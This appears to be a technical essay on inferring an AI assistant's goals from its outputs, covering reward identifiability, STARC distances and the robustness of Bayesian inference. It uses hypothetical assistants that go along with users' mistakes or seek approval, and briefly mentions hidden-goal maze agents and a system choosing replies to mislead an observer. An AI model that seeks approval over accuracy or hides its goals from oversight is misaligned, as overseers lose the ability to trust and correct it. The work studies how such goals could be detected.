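An optimal system always gives one of its best replies, so an observer can learn little from its outputs about how it values the others. Suppose an assistant can correct a mistake, change the subject or go along with the mistake, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. A second assistant has rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 for the same replies. If both are optimal, both always correct the mistake, and an observer can't tell them apart from any number of outputs. But if a filter blocked corrections, the first would change the subject and the second would go along with the mistake.

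A Boltzmann-rational assistant with β = 1.4 would correct 47% of the time, give its second choice 41% of the time and give its third choice 12% of the time. The observer can read the ranking from these frequencies. In general, the logarithm of each action's probability, relative to the most likely action, gives

A\*(s, a) = (1/β) log [π(a|s) / max π(a′|s)],

which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. It measures how much the system loses by taking action a once and choosing optimally afterwards. If V\*(s) is the best expected total from situation s, then

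A\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV\*(S′)] − V\*(s).

This is the original reward after redistribution and shaping with V\* as the potential. The losses are therefore a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that systems with maximal causal entropy reveal exactly as much about the true reward as these losses do.

Skalse and Abate show that an optimal system's policy is certain to reveal the whole ranking only when there is one situation with two possible actions, as with the original assistant that either corrects or goes along. In any larger environment, some reward functions share their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. An optimal system may also break ties in a fixed way, so the observer can't tell whether a reply it never gives is worse or just as good. And it may never enter some situations, which leaves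 the rewards there almost unconstrained.

If a judge comparing two texts always prefers the better one, a gap of 0.1 in reward looks the same as a gap of 10. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the better text more often when the gap is larger, so how often the judge errs reveals the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. The sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C can't tell whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C.

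Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. An observer who is wrong about how a system makes mistakes will also be wrong about the sizes, sometimes badly. The advantage also requires a lot of data when mistakes are rare. At β = 14, an assistant with a reward gap of 1 would go along with a mistake about once in 1.2 million replies.

### Measuring what is left

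An observer rarely recovers a reward function exactly, so they need to measure how far off an estimate is. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between rewards, is a poor measure because it can be huge between reward functions that differ only in scale and tiny between ones with opposite rankings. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that avoid both problems. The version Skalse and Abate use as their standard has three steps.

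The first step removes shaping and redistribution. Among all the reward functions that these changes can produce from R, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards, written c(R). An alternative that is easier to estimate in large environments uses the expected total V^π of some fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)].

If π is the policy of correcting at the first opportunity in the clarifying-question example, the original reward for asking becomes 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. The shaped reward becomes 1.8 − 1 + 0.9 × (−1), which is also −0.1.

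The second step removes scale by dividing c(R) by its length ‖c(R)‖, the square root of its summed squares. If every reward in c(R) is zero, it stays as it is. The third step takes half the Euclidean distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

For a single choice among three replies, the first step just subtracts the average reward. Rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) become (0.37, 0.27, −0.63), and dividing by this vector's length, 0.78, gives (0.47, 0.34, −0.81).

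| First reward function | Second reward function | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, 0) | (15, 14, 5) | 19.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9, 0) | (1, 0, 0.9) | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| (0.01, 0.009, 0) | (−0.01, −0.009, 0) | 0.03 | 1 |

The reward functions in the first pair differ only by scaling and a constant. Those in the second pair share a best reply, so an optimal system could have either one, but they rank the replies very differently. The distance depends only on the angle between the two standardised reward functions. Unrelated reward functions, meaning those at right angles, are about 0.71 apart, so an estimate that far from the truth is no better than an unrelated guess.

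The distance is useful because it limits how much the observer can lose by relying on the wrong reward function. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals of policy π under R₁ and R₂. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U depends on the environment but not on the reward functions. The left side is the regret, the reward that R₁ counts as lost when someone follows R₂ and moves from π₁ to π₂. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: some such move costs at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case, although the bounds don't say how small is small enough in a given environment.

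They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The distance correlated at 0.86 with the regret between optimal policies, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, their estimate was about 0.9, out of a maximum of 2, for two reward functions whose true distance is zero. They think sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates still ranked the test reward functions correctly, so for now the method may be safer for comparing candidates than for certifying one.

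### What a system wants and how it plans

These results assume that the observer already has the correct behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether the observer could learn that model from the same behaviour. They call the model a planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function has a planner that makes the pair compatible with π, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

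Suppose an assistant corrects every mistake in arithmetic and goes along with every mistake in history. Most people would say that it aims for accuracy but knows little history. Other pairs fit just as well:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Seeks reward, but knows little history | Accuracy |
| Behaves this way whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the assistant does, 0 for anything else |
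| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the assistant does, 0 for anything else |
| The planner in the first row, with the sign of every reward reversed | Inaccuracy |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The last pair produces the same behaviour because they define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) and the two reversals cancel. Under this pair, the assistant wants people to be misinformed and is systematically bad at getting what it wants.

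Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate or sign-reversed pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. The sign-reversed pair adds only two reversals to the original pair, so the two are about equally complex.

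The argument has a gap, because pairs with "about the same" complexity can have very different probabilities. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, ten more bits mean odds of about a thousand to one. But the constant depends on the programming language, and the proof doesn't show that the wrong pair is the one that needs the extra bits. An observer who relies on them is using an arbitrary feature of the language to judge whether the assistant wants people to be right or wrong.

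Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational, so separating a person's mistakes from their aims requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The proofs apply to any system, but this evidence is about people and may not carry over to an AI system with a simple objective and a simple planner.

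Better predictions don't identify the goal either. The shortest program for "behaves this way whatever the reward" might work out what a system that seeks accuracy but knows little history would do, and then do that. Its predictions would match those of the sensible explanation, but the behaviour would count as habit rather than an attempt at accuracy. This ambiguity matters to an observer who wants to know which outputs are mistakes or to help the system get what it wants, though not to one who only wants to forecast outputs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if a machine tried to serve a person on this basis, some compatible reward function would make its regret at least half the maximum possible, whatever policy it chose.

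### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about the planner or the reward function. They call these normative assumptions because observation can't supply them. Even weak ones help. Assuming that the assistant does better than chance at achieving its goal rules out inaccuracy as that goal. Allowing rewards only for accuracy and approval rules out the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the assistant does, because that function would have to treat arithmetic and history differently. People routinely judge one another's aims and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind. But those assumptions developed for judging people and may be wrong for a language model.

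The observer could also watch the system in several tasks, which works well when the planner is known. An observer who sees the assistant both where 25% of users argue and where 50% do can use the two average rewards for a correction to work out the separate rewards for thanks and for arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching an optimal system across a full enough range of environments removes this sort of ambiguity, and Skalse and Abate cite a similar result by Cao and colleagues (2021) for maximal causal entropy. When the planner is unknown, more tasks don't help in the same way, because the two sign reversals cancel in every task.

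Tasks in which the observer knows the goal are more useful, because they reveal the planner directly. If a system reliably earns high reward on a known reward function, the observer can rule out a planner that seeks low reward, provided the system plans the same way for its unknown goals. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties.

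For AI systems, the observer may also know how training worked. If developers trained a model to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, and training reached the optimum, then the observer knows the planner from the training procedure and needs the outputs only to infer the reward function. An observer of people is never in nearly so good a position. But this knowledge only establishes how the policy relates to the training reward, and the system's internal objective could still be something else. If the reward favoured accuracy, a system that wanted inaccuracy and always chose what it wanted least would have earned the same reward. Training seems very unlikely to produce two reversals that gain nothing, but the outputs can't confirm that judgement about training.

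Knowing the procedure also doesn't always reveal the goal of a system that plans well. Hubinger and colleagues describe a door-seeking and a red-seeking maze agent that could come from the same training and plan equally well.

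## How far does an error in the learned model move the observer's belief?

If every log-probability in the learned channel is within ε of its true value, the errors can shift the log-odds between two goals by at most 2nε after n independent outputs. A small error therefore has little effect when the observer has few outputs, but the bound grows with each additional output.

### Errors add up in log-odds

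Write e(y, θ) = log q(y|θ) − log p(y|θ) for the error in the learned log-probability of output y under goal θ. The learned log-odds between two goals θ₁ and θ₂ differ from the true log-odds by

Σ [e(yᵢ, θ₁) − e(yᵢ, θ₂)].

If no error is larger than ε in either direction, each term lies between −2ε and 2ε, so the sum of n terms lies between −2nε and 2nε. The odds can be wrong by a factor of up to exp(2nε). For ε = 0.05:

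| Outputs | Largest shift in log-odds | Largest factor in the odds | Largest change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 38% to 62% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.4 | 27% to 73% |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 | 0.7% to 99.3% |

An ε of 0.05 is already hard to achieve, because every probability in the learned model must be within about 5% of its true value. An accuracy-seeking assistant goes along with a mistake 20% of the time, so an observer would have to estimate that figure to within one percentage point, which would take about 6,000 test replies.

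Suppose the observer of the assistant that serves the general public has learned correction rates of 75% for an assistant that seeks accuracy and 45% for one that seeks approval, when the true rates are 80% and 40%. Each correction adds 0.51 to the log-odds of accuracy instead of 0.69, and each failure to correct subtracts 0.79 instead of 1.10. Seven corrections and three failures give log-odds of 1.21 instead of 1.56, so the observer's belief that the assistant seeks accuracy is 77% instead of 83%.

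The largest error in this channel is 0.22, for going along under the accuracy goal, which the observer puts at 25% when it is really 20%. With ε = 0.22 the bound allows a shift of about 4.5, but the actual shift is only 0.35 because most of the error cancelled. Errors on the seven corrections lowered the log-odds by 1.28, and errors on the three failures raised them by 0.93. Some cancellation is common because probabilities sum to one, so a channel that underestimates one reply must overestimate another. With ten corrections in a row, nothing would cancel, and the log-odds would be off by 1.8. Even then the belief would fall only from 99.9% to 99.4%, because the evidence would be so strong.

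The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the evidence. If the observer starts with even odds and the outputs favour one goal by more than 2ε each on average, an error cannot change which goal looks more likely. The ten replies favour accuracy by 0.156 each, so this holds for any ε below 0.078. With ε = 0.05, the observer's belief in accuracy must lie between 64% and 93%. With ε = 0.1, it could be anywhere from 39% to 97%. More replies in the same proportions would increase both the evidence and the possible error. Whether the evidence would outweigh the error with unlimited data is a separate question.

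The worst case also assumes that every error shifts the odds in the same direction. If each error were +0.05 or −0.05 at random, independently for each output and goal, 100 outputs would typically shift the odds by a factor of about 2, not 22,000. Such cancellation is unreliable, because a learned channel that is wrong about one correction will usually be wrong about the next in the same direction, as the observer's channel is here.

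For language models, n can also be larger than the number of replies, because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens. An error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens. Even if Amram's base model had been within 0.05 on each of the thirty answers, the summed log-odds could have been off by 3, which is a factor of 20 in the odds.

### From two goals to many

The 2nε bound compares two goals at a time, but an observer with a posterior over a continuous range of reward weights needs to know how far the whole distribution can move. A bound on the worst error may also be needlessly strict if the learned channel is inaccurate only for a few implausible goals. In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2020) proved a general theorem that uses the average error instead.

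Let D be the fixed set of outputs. The misfit of a goal is the amount by which it explains D worse than the best goal does:

m(θ) = max log p(D|θ′) − log p(D|θ),

where the maximum runs over all goals θ′. The best-fitting goal has misfit 0. Write m̂(θ) for the misfit under the learned channel, and

Z = E[exp(−m(θ))], Ẑ = E[exp(−m̂(θ))],

where E averages over the prior. Z is the marginal likelihood of the data, also called the evidence, measured relative to the likelihood of the best goal. It lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if nearly every goal explains the outputs well, and close to 0 if only a small part of the prior does.

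The theorem bounds the distance between the true and learned posteriors by a constant times the average error in the misfit. The constant depends on how one measures the distance between posteriors. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of goals. Hellinger distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. For the ten replies, with even prior odds, Z is 0.61 and Ẑ is 0.65, which gives:

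| Distance | Constant | Error in the misfit | Bound | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1/Z | average size | 0.29 | 0.055 |
| Hellinger | 1/min(Z, Ẑ) | root mean square | 0.40 | 0.069 |
| KL divergence | 2/min(Z, Ẑ) | average size | 0.57 | 0.009 |

The total variation bound is loose by a factor of five, and the KL divergence bound by a factor of about sixty. The bounds are useful mainly for showing what the error depends on.

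To bound the total variation, write the true posterior as the prior times exp(−m)/Z and the learned one as the prior times exp(−m̂)/Ẑ. They differ through the change in exp(−m) and the change in Z. The change in exp(−m) is never larger than the change in m, because the exponential curve's slope is at most 1 in size when misfits are positive. Averaged over the prior and divided by Z, this change contributes at most E|m − m̂|/Z. By the same reasoning, the change in Z contributes at most the same amount. Total variation is at most half the sum of the two contributions, so it is also at most E|m − m̂|/Z.

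A similar bound holds for an error in the prior, with a constant of 2/Z for total variation. An observer who assigned accuracy a prior probability of 60% instead of 50% would end at 88% instead of 83%. That is a change of about 0.05, while the bound is 0.33.

### Why the constants grow

More outputs usually make Z smaller, because fewer goals fit almost as well as the best one. Take the earlier case of an unknown weight w on accuracy, with every w equally likely at first. If the assistant goes on correcting 70% of mistakes, Z falls roughly with the square root of the number of replies:

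| Replies | Corrections | Z | 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.095 | 10.5 |

If the data can determine k weights, Z falls roughly as n^(−k/2), so with ten weights, ten times as much data multiplies 1/Z by about 100,000. With two pure goals and even prior odds, Z is always at least one half, because the best-fitting goal alone contributes that much. A short list of candidate goals therefore keeps 1/Z small, but this assumes that the true goal is on the list.

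The error in the misfit also grows with the number of replies. If each log-probability is within ε of its true value, the misfit over n replies can be off by as much as 2nε. For the mixed goal with ε = 0.01, the total-variation bound is 0.28 after ten replies and 6.7 after a hundred. The second bound is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

The growth in 1/Z reflects a real increase in the inference's sensitivity to error. After 1,000 replies the posterior for w is concentrated in a small part of the range, so an error there matters far more than its average over the prior suggests. Suppose the learned misfit is too high by 1 for weights between 0.7 and 0.8 and correct everywhere else. The average error over the prior is 0.1, but the posterior probability that w exceeds 0.7 falls from about a half to about a quarter. Sprungk notes that Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that,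 when no single parameter value has positive prior probability, 1/Z is exactly the greatest rate at which the posterior responds to small changes in the prior.

This is consistent with the familiar result that data eventually overwhelm the prior, because that result requires a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Sprungk points out that removing a tiny neighbourhood of the true parameter from the prior changes the prior very little in total variation. With enough data, however, the original posterior concentrates on the truth and the altered one on some other value, so the total variation between them approaches 1.

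Total variation counts two posteriors concentrated on reward weights of w = 0.70 and w = 0.71 as completely different, even though the difference would hardly matter to an observer. The Wasserstein distance between them is small because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one posterior into the other. Sprungk proved a bound for this distance as well, with a constant of twice the prior's spread divided by the square of the smaller of Z and Ẑ. Sensitivity to model error can also grow under this distance as the posterior concentrates.

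An upper bound that grows does not prove that the error grows. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, supplied the missing half. They start from the error that remains after both posteriors have been scaled to sum to one,

r(θ) = m(θ) − m̂(θ) + log(Z/Ẑ),

which is the log of the learned posterior probability over the true one. Errors shared by every goal cancel in r, as they do in the log-odds. If M and M̂ are the largest misfits of any goal under the two channels, then

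½ · min(exp(−M)/Z, exp(−M̂)/Ẑ) · E|r| ≤ total variation ≤ ½ · E|r| / min(Z, Ẑ).

For the ten replies, this puts the total variation between 0.030 and 0.143. The true value, 0.055, lies in that range, and the upper bound is half of Sprungk's. Because the lower bound also divides by the evidence, Cvetković and Lie conclude that sensitivity in general must increase as the evidence shrinks, whereas the earlier theorem showed only that it can increase.

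For example, suppose that some goals fit the outputs perfectly and all the others have a misfit of 3. If half the prior is on the goals that fit, Z is 0.53 and exp(−M)/Z is 0.09. If only 5% of the prior is on them, Z is 0.10 and exp(−M)/Z is 0.51. For a small error of the same average size E|r|, the lower bound is more than five times as high in the second case. An observer who spreads the prior over many goals that turn out to fit badly therefore needs a more accurate channel.

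The lower bound guarantees this growth only if the largest misfit, M, stays the same. M usually grows in proportion to n, and exp(−M) then falls much faster than Z. With two pure goals and 70 corrections in 100 replies, the lower bound is about three in ten million. The actual change in belief is about five in a million, because both channels leave the observer almost certain that the assistant seeks accuracy. So more data does not always make the belief more sensitive to model error. The belief is most sensitive when several goals still fit about equally well and a small error can decide between them.

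### Nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

These guarantees all require the learned channel to be accurate for the outputs that the observer saw. Closeness in the more natural sense, where two channels give nearly the same probabilities to outputs overall, guarantees almost nothing. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that two people who use arbitrarily similar models and see the same data can reach opposite conclusions, which they call brittleness.

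In one example, an observer wants to know the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, and sees a single value, 0.5, recorded to some fine resolution. Model A has one parameter θ, with a uniform prior, and puts most of its probability near 1 when θ is near 1 and near 0 when θ is near 0. Its posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model B is the same except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where it multiplies the probability by 10⁻⁹ unless θ is at least 0.999. Narrowing the gap brings the two models arbitrarily close in total variation. But under model B, a value in the gap almost certainly means that θ is at least 0.999, so the estimate of the mean jumps to nearly 1. A third model, which makes the exception for θ at most 0.001 instead, gives an estimate near 0.

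The general theorem covers most standard models with continuous outcomes. No matter how small the allowed difference between models, if the data are precise enough, some permitted model gives a posterior estimate at or above the top of the range possible under the prior, and another gives one at or below the bottom. This holds for any number of data points.

Owhadi and colleagues also report that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. An assistant with a limit on reply length has a finite number of possible replies, but the number is so large that this result offers little reassurance. A particular reply of a hundred words might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under either goal. If the learned channel gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁹ under approval, the total variation between the channels changes by less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no feasible test would detect the difference. Yet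 seeing that one reply shifts the observer's log-odds by 20.7 towards accuracy, which multiplies the odds by a billion.

Sprungk replied that brittleness and stability do not contradict each other, because they rely on different measures of "nearly identical". The brittleness theorem compares channels by

max over θ of Σ |p(y|θ) − q(y|θ)|, summed over outputs y.

This adds up the differences over all the outputs that might have occurred, so it hardly registers a large relative error on one improbable output. Stability returns if one compares the channels by

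max over y of E|p(y|θ) − q(y|θ)|, averaged over the prior for θ.

This measure bounds the error for every output, including the one the observer saw. Dividing the measure by the prior probability of that output gives an upper bound on the total variation distance between the posteriors.

The reply settles the mathematical question but leaves the observer with a practical problem. Comparing a learned channel with samples of a system's outputs mostly checks the first kind of closeness. To check the second kind for one long output, the observer would have to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to within a small fraction of its value, and no one will see the same output often enough to do that by counting.

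Critics may object that the bad models are contrived, with a gap placed exactly where the data fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that any worst-case analysis involves choosing the worst case after seeing the data, and that these models are "directions of instability" rather than isolated oddities. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't show that training a neural network on real outputs would produce such an error by accident. The worst case would matter more if the observed system could choose replies to which the observer's model assigns the wrong probabilities.

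Grouping the outputs partly protects the observer from errors in the learned model. If the observer records only whether the assistant corrects a mistake or goes along with it, each outcome has a true probability of at least 0.2 under both goals. A learned channel within 0.01 of the true one in total variation then has log-probability errors of at most about 0.05, and the 2nε bound applies. However, the observer loses any evidence in the wording, which was the only evidence Amram had.

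Owhadi and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. In another example, they require every model under consideration to give the observed data a probability within a factor k of some reference value. At k = 1 all the models predict the data equally well, so the data cannot change anyone's mind and the inference is perfectly stable. The prior allows an estimate of at most 0.5 for the quantity of interest. As k grows, the highest possible posterior estimate becomes

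1 / (1 + 1/k²),

which is 0.8 at k = 2 and 0.99 at k = 10. If the limit applies to each of n data points separately, with a factor of e^ε, the expression becomes 1/(1 + exp(−2nε)). This is the belief that results from starting at even odds and shifting the log-odds by 2nε. Here ε measures how far models may disagree about each data point, so the disagreement that lets an observer learn from data also lets a bad choice of model mislead them.

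An observer cannot avoid brittleness by specifying any finite number of facts about the model, such as the average length of replies or the average correction rate, if everything else remains open. Owhadi and Scovel (2015) explain this in an update also called *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. In one case from the earlier paper, the observer fixes only a uniform prior for the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The prior estimate of the mean is 0.5. After a single data point recorded to within a millionth, the highest estimate consistent with this information is at least 0.9. Inference is robust when the possible priors differ in only finitely many ways. An observer who commits to a Boltzmann rule with a fixed list of reward weights gets this robustness by assuming that the rule is right.

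### Hidden states that change over time

We have so far assumed that a system's goal stays the same throughout the observations. If the hidden quantity keeps changing, old outputs gradually become irrelevant, and the effect of old errors can fade too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) proved a bound on this effect in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. The beliefs in their paper are about the hidden state of an environment, such as what a user currently intends or believes, not the goals of an AI system.

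In this setting, the observer has two learned models. The transition model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. At every step, the observer uses the transition model to predict the next state, then applies Bayes' theorem with the observation model. Both models are slightly wrong, so every step adds a new error and carries forward some of the error from earlier steps.

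How much of the old error survives depends on two overlaps. Take any two states and compare the probabilities that they give to each possible next state, adding up the smaller of the two probabilities each time. The lowest total for any pair of states and any action is κ_P. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some two states can never lead to the same place. The same calculation for observations gives κ_Φ, which is high when observations reveal little about the state. Both are worst-case figures over all the model parameters under consideration. Zolnouri and Cayci then define

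α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

and assume that α is below 1. If c is the limit on the new error at each step, the expected error after a step is at most α times the expected error before it, plus c. Starting from a correct belief, the expected total variation after t steps is therefore at most

c(1 + α + α² + … + α^(t−1)) = c(1 − α^t)/(1 − α),

which never exceeds c/(1 − α), however long the observer watches. The limit c grows in proportion to the errors in the parameters of the two models.

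In an example with four states, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the expected error stays below about 8.5c. An error made twenty steps ago contributes at most 8% of its original size to the bound. The bound holds on average over observations from the true model, so the error on an unlucky sequence can exceed it. Zolnouri and Cayci also prove that, with high probability, the error averaged over time in a single sequence is at most 2c/(1 − α) plus terms that shrink as the sequence gets longer.

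Even when errors fade, they can reduce the reward of someone who acts on the beliefs. Li and Stoltz (2026), in *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, studied a learner who repeatedly chooses among actions while a hidden state changes, as when an economy moves between growth and crisis. In the simpler of their two models, the reward lost over T rounds, compared with the best choices, would grow roughly as T^(1/2) for a learner who knew the correct beliefs. Their bound for a learner who must estimate the beliefs grows as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds that is 100 for the first learner and 1,000 for the second. Their harder model also requires a condition under which the influence of the process's past fades.

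This forgetting does not occur when the goal never changes. Two different goals then never lead to the same next state, so κ_P is 0 and α = 4 − 3κ_Φ. This is at least 1 whatever the outputs are like, so the bound does not apply. The condition α < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that errors accumulate. In the assistant example, however, they do accumulate, because every correction adds the same error of 0.18 to the log-odds and nothing later removes it.

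A goal that changed only occasionally would not satisfy the condition either. Suppose the assistant switched between accuracy and approval with probability s after each reply, and corrected 80% of mistakes under one goal and 40% under the other. Then κ_P = 2s and κ_Φ = 0.6, so α = 2.2(1 − 2s), which is below 1 only if s is above 0.27. Zolnouri and Cayci compare their condition with a weaker one that McDonald and Yüksel found in 2020, which is enough for an observer with correct models to forget a wrong starting belief. The weaker condition would still require s above 0.14 in this example, and an assistant that changed its goal that often would hardly have a goal in the ordinary sense.

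## What does the observer come to believe as outputs accumulate?

As outputs accumulate, the observer becomes increasingly certain of the goal whose predicted outputs are closest, in KL divergence, to the system's actual outputs. This is the system's own goal if the learned channel is right, but if the channel is wrong, it may be a different goal, and further outputs then make the observer more confident in the wrong goal. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this with an error in the prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally won't correct a wrong model.

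### A tactful assistant that seems to want approval

Suppose the assistant that serves the general public does seek accuracy, but is more tactful than the reference systems from which the observer learned the channel. It picked up a habit of politeness in training and corrects only 58% of mistakes. The observer still expects 80% from an accuracy-seeker and 40% from an approval-seeker, so a correction adds 0.69 to the log-odds of accuracy and a failure subtracts 1.10. The average change per reply is

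0.58 × 0.693 − 0.42 × 1.099 ≈ −0.059.

Each reply therefore favours the wrong goal by about 0.06 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. That is very little evidence, but after 100 replies it comes to 5.9, or odds of about 380 to 1 that the assistant seeks approval. The number of corrections varies by chance, so some observers will do better for a while:

| Replies | Typical odds for approval | Chance that accuracy is still ahead |
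|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 to 1 | 33% |
| 100 | 380 to 1 | 24% |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10²⁵ to 1 | 1.6% |

The two kinds of evidence balance when c log 2 = (1 − c) log 3, where c is the correction rate. The observer's conclusion therefore changes at c ≈ 61%. With enough replies, the observer would correctly identify an assistant that corrected 62% of mistakes.

Neither goal predicts the tactful assistant's behaviour well. The KL divergence of its actual behaviour from the observer's prediction is 0.125 for accuracy and 0.066 for approval. An observer who compared the actual correction rate with both predictions would notice the mismatch, but Bayes' theorem only compares the candidate goals with each other. A belief of 45% in accuracy and 55% in approval would predict the actual rate of 58%, since 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.58. The posterior does not stay there, because it concerns which single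 goal produced all the replies, and the learned channel gives a rate of 80% for accuracy and 40% for approval.

### Why the posterior settles on the nearest goal

Let p₀(y) be the true probability of each output, and write q_θ for the learned distribution of outputs under goal θ. The evidence for θ over a rival θ′, averaged over n outputs, is

(1/n) Σ log [q(yᵢ|θ) / q(yᵢ|θ′)].

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. Here the expected value is

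KL(p₀‖q_θ′) − KL(p₀‖q_θ),

because the terms in log p₀ cancel. If θ is closer to the truth than θ′, this difference is positive, and the odds in favour of θ grow roughly as exp(n × difference). The prior odds are a fixed factor, so they eventually stop mattering. For a finite list of goals with one nearest member, this is essentially the whole proof.

A continuous range of reward weights is harder to analyse. The law of large numbers applies to one rival at a time, and among infinitely many rivals there may always be some that fit the latest data by luck. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives conditions under which the posterior still concentrates on a limited set of parameters, the "asymptotic carrier", which depends on the model, the prior's range and the true distribution of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian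 Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior concentrates around the parameters with the smallest KL divergence, even in models with infinitely many parameters, and derives how fast this happens.

Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The outputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The smallest KL divergence is finite, so the nearest parameter gives some probability to everything the system actually produces.
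- The prior gives enough probability to parameters that are almost as close as the nearest one.
- The model is not too complex. For any given distance from the nearest parameter, a limited number of convex sets must cover the rivals at that distance, and a statistical test must be able to reject each set.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave a simpler proof and examples where the posterior fails to concentrate at the nearest parameter even though the prior covers it. They credit Shalizi (2009) with results for outputs that are not independent. The channels used for AI goals mostly avoid the difficult cases. A Boltzmann rule with a weighted sum of features is an exponential model, and Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, showed that such models behave well under mild assumptions.

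These results hold in the limit, which can be a long way off. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports experiments in which, contrary to the model, about half of the data points were identical and gave the observer almost no information. Standard Bayesian inference predicted badly, overstated how good its predictions were, and recovered only slowly. Raising the maximum number of explanatory variables from 50 to 100 delayed the recovery further, although the extra variables did no harm when the model was correct. The paper found that most other priors did not help. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, attributes more of the problem to the prior. In a related example with 40 weights and 100 data points, Bochkina calculates that the prior pulls the estimate well away from the nearest parameter, and that a less informative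 prior would largely prevent this. Under either explanation, an observer with hundreds of text features and a few hundred replies should not assume they are near the limit.

### Nearest in what sense?

The observer can still infer the right goal despite some errors in the channel. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that the effect of a wrong model on the parameters of interest "can range from non-existent to profound". For example, suppose the observer's only error is to assume that β is 1.4 when it is 1. An accuracy-seeking assistant then corrects 73% of mistakes and an approval-seeking one 43%. The first rate is above 61% and the second is below it, as the observer expects, so the observer still reaches the right verdict in each case. Tact is a more harmful error because it makes one goal's outputs resemble the other's.

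KL divergence also gives enormous weight to outputs that the channel treats as nearly impossible. Jewson explains that −log q grows without limit as q approaches zero, so slightly altering a model's tails or removing an outlier can change which parameter is nearest. Suppose an accuracy-seeking assistant behaves as expected, except that it occasionally gives the user an extravagant compliment. If the learned channel gives that reply a probability of one in a billion under accuracy and one in a hundred under approval, each compliment subtracts 16 from the log-odds of accuracy over approval. Ordinary replies add an average of 0.33. If slightly more than 2% of replies are compliments, the observer will end up certain that the assistant seeks approval, even though the other replies favour accuracy on average.

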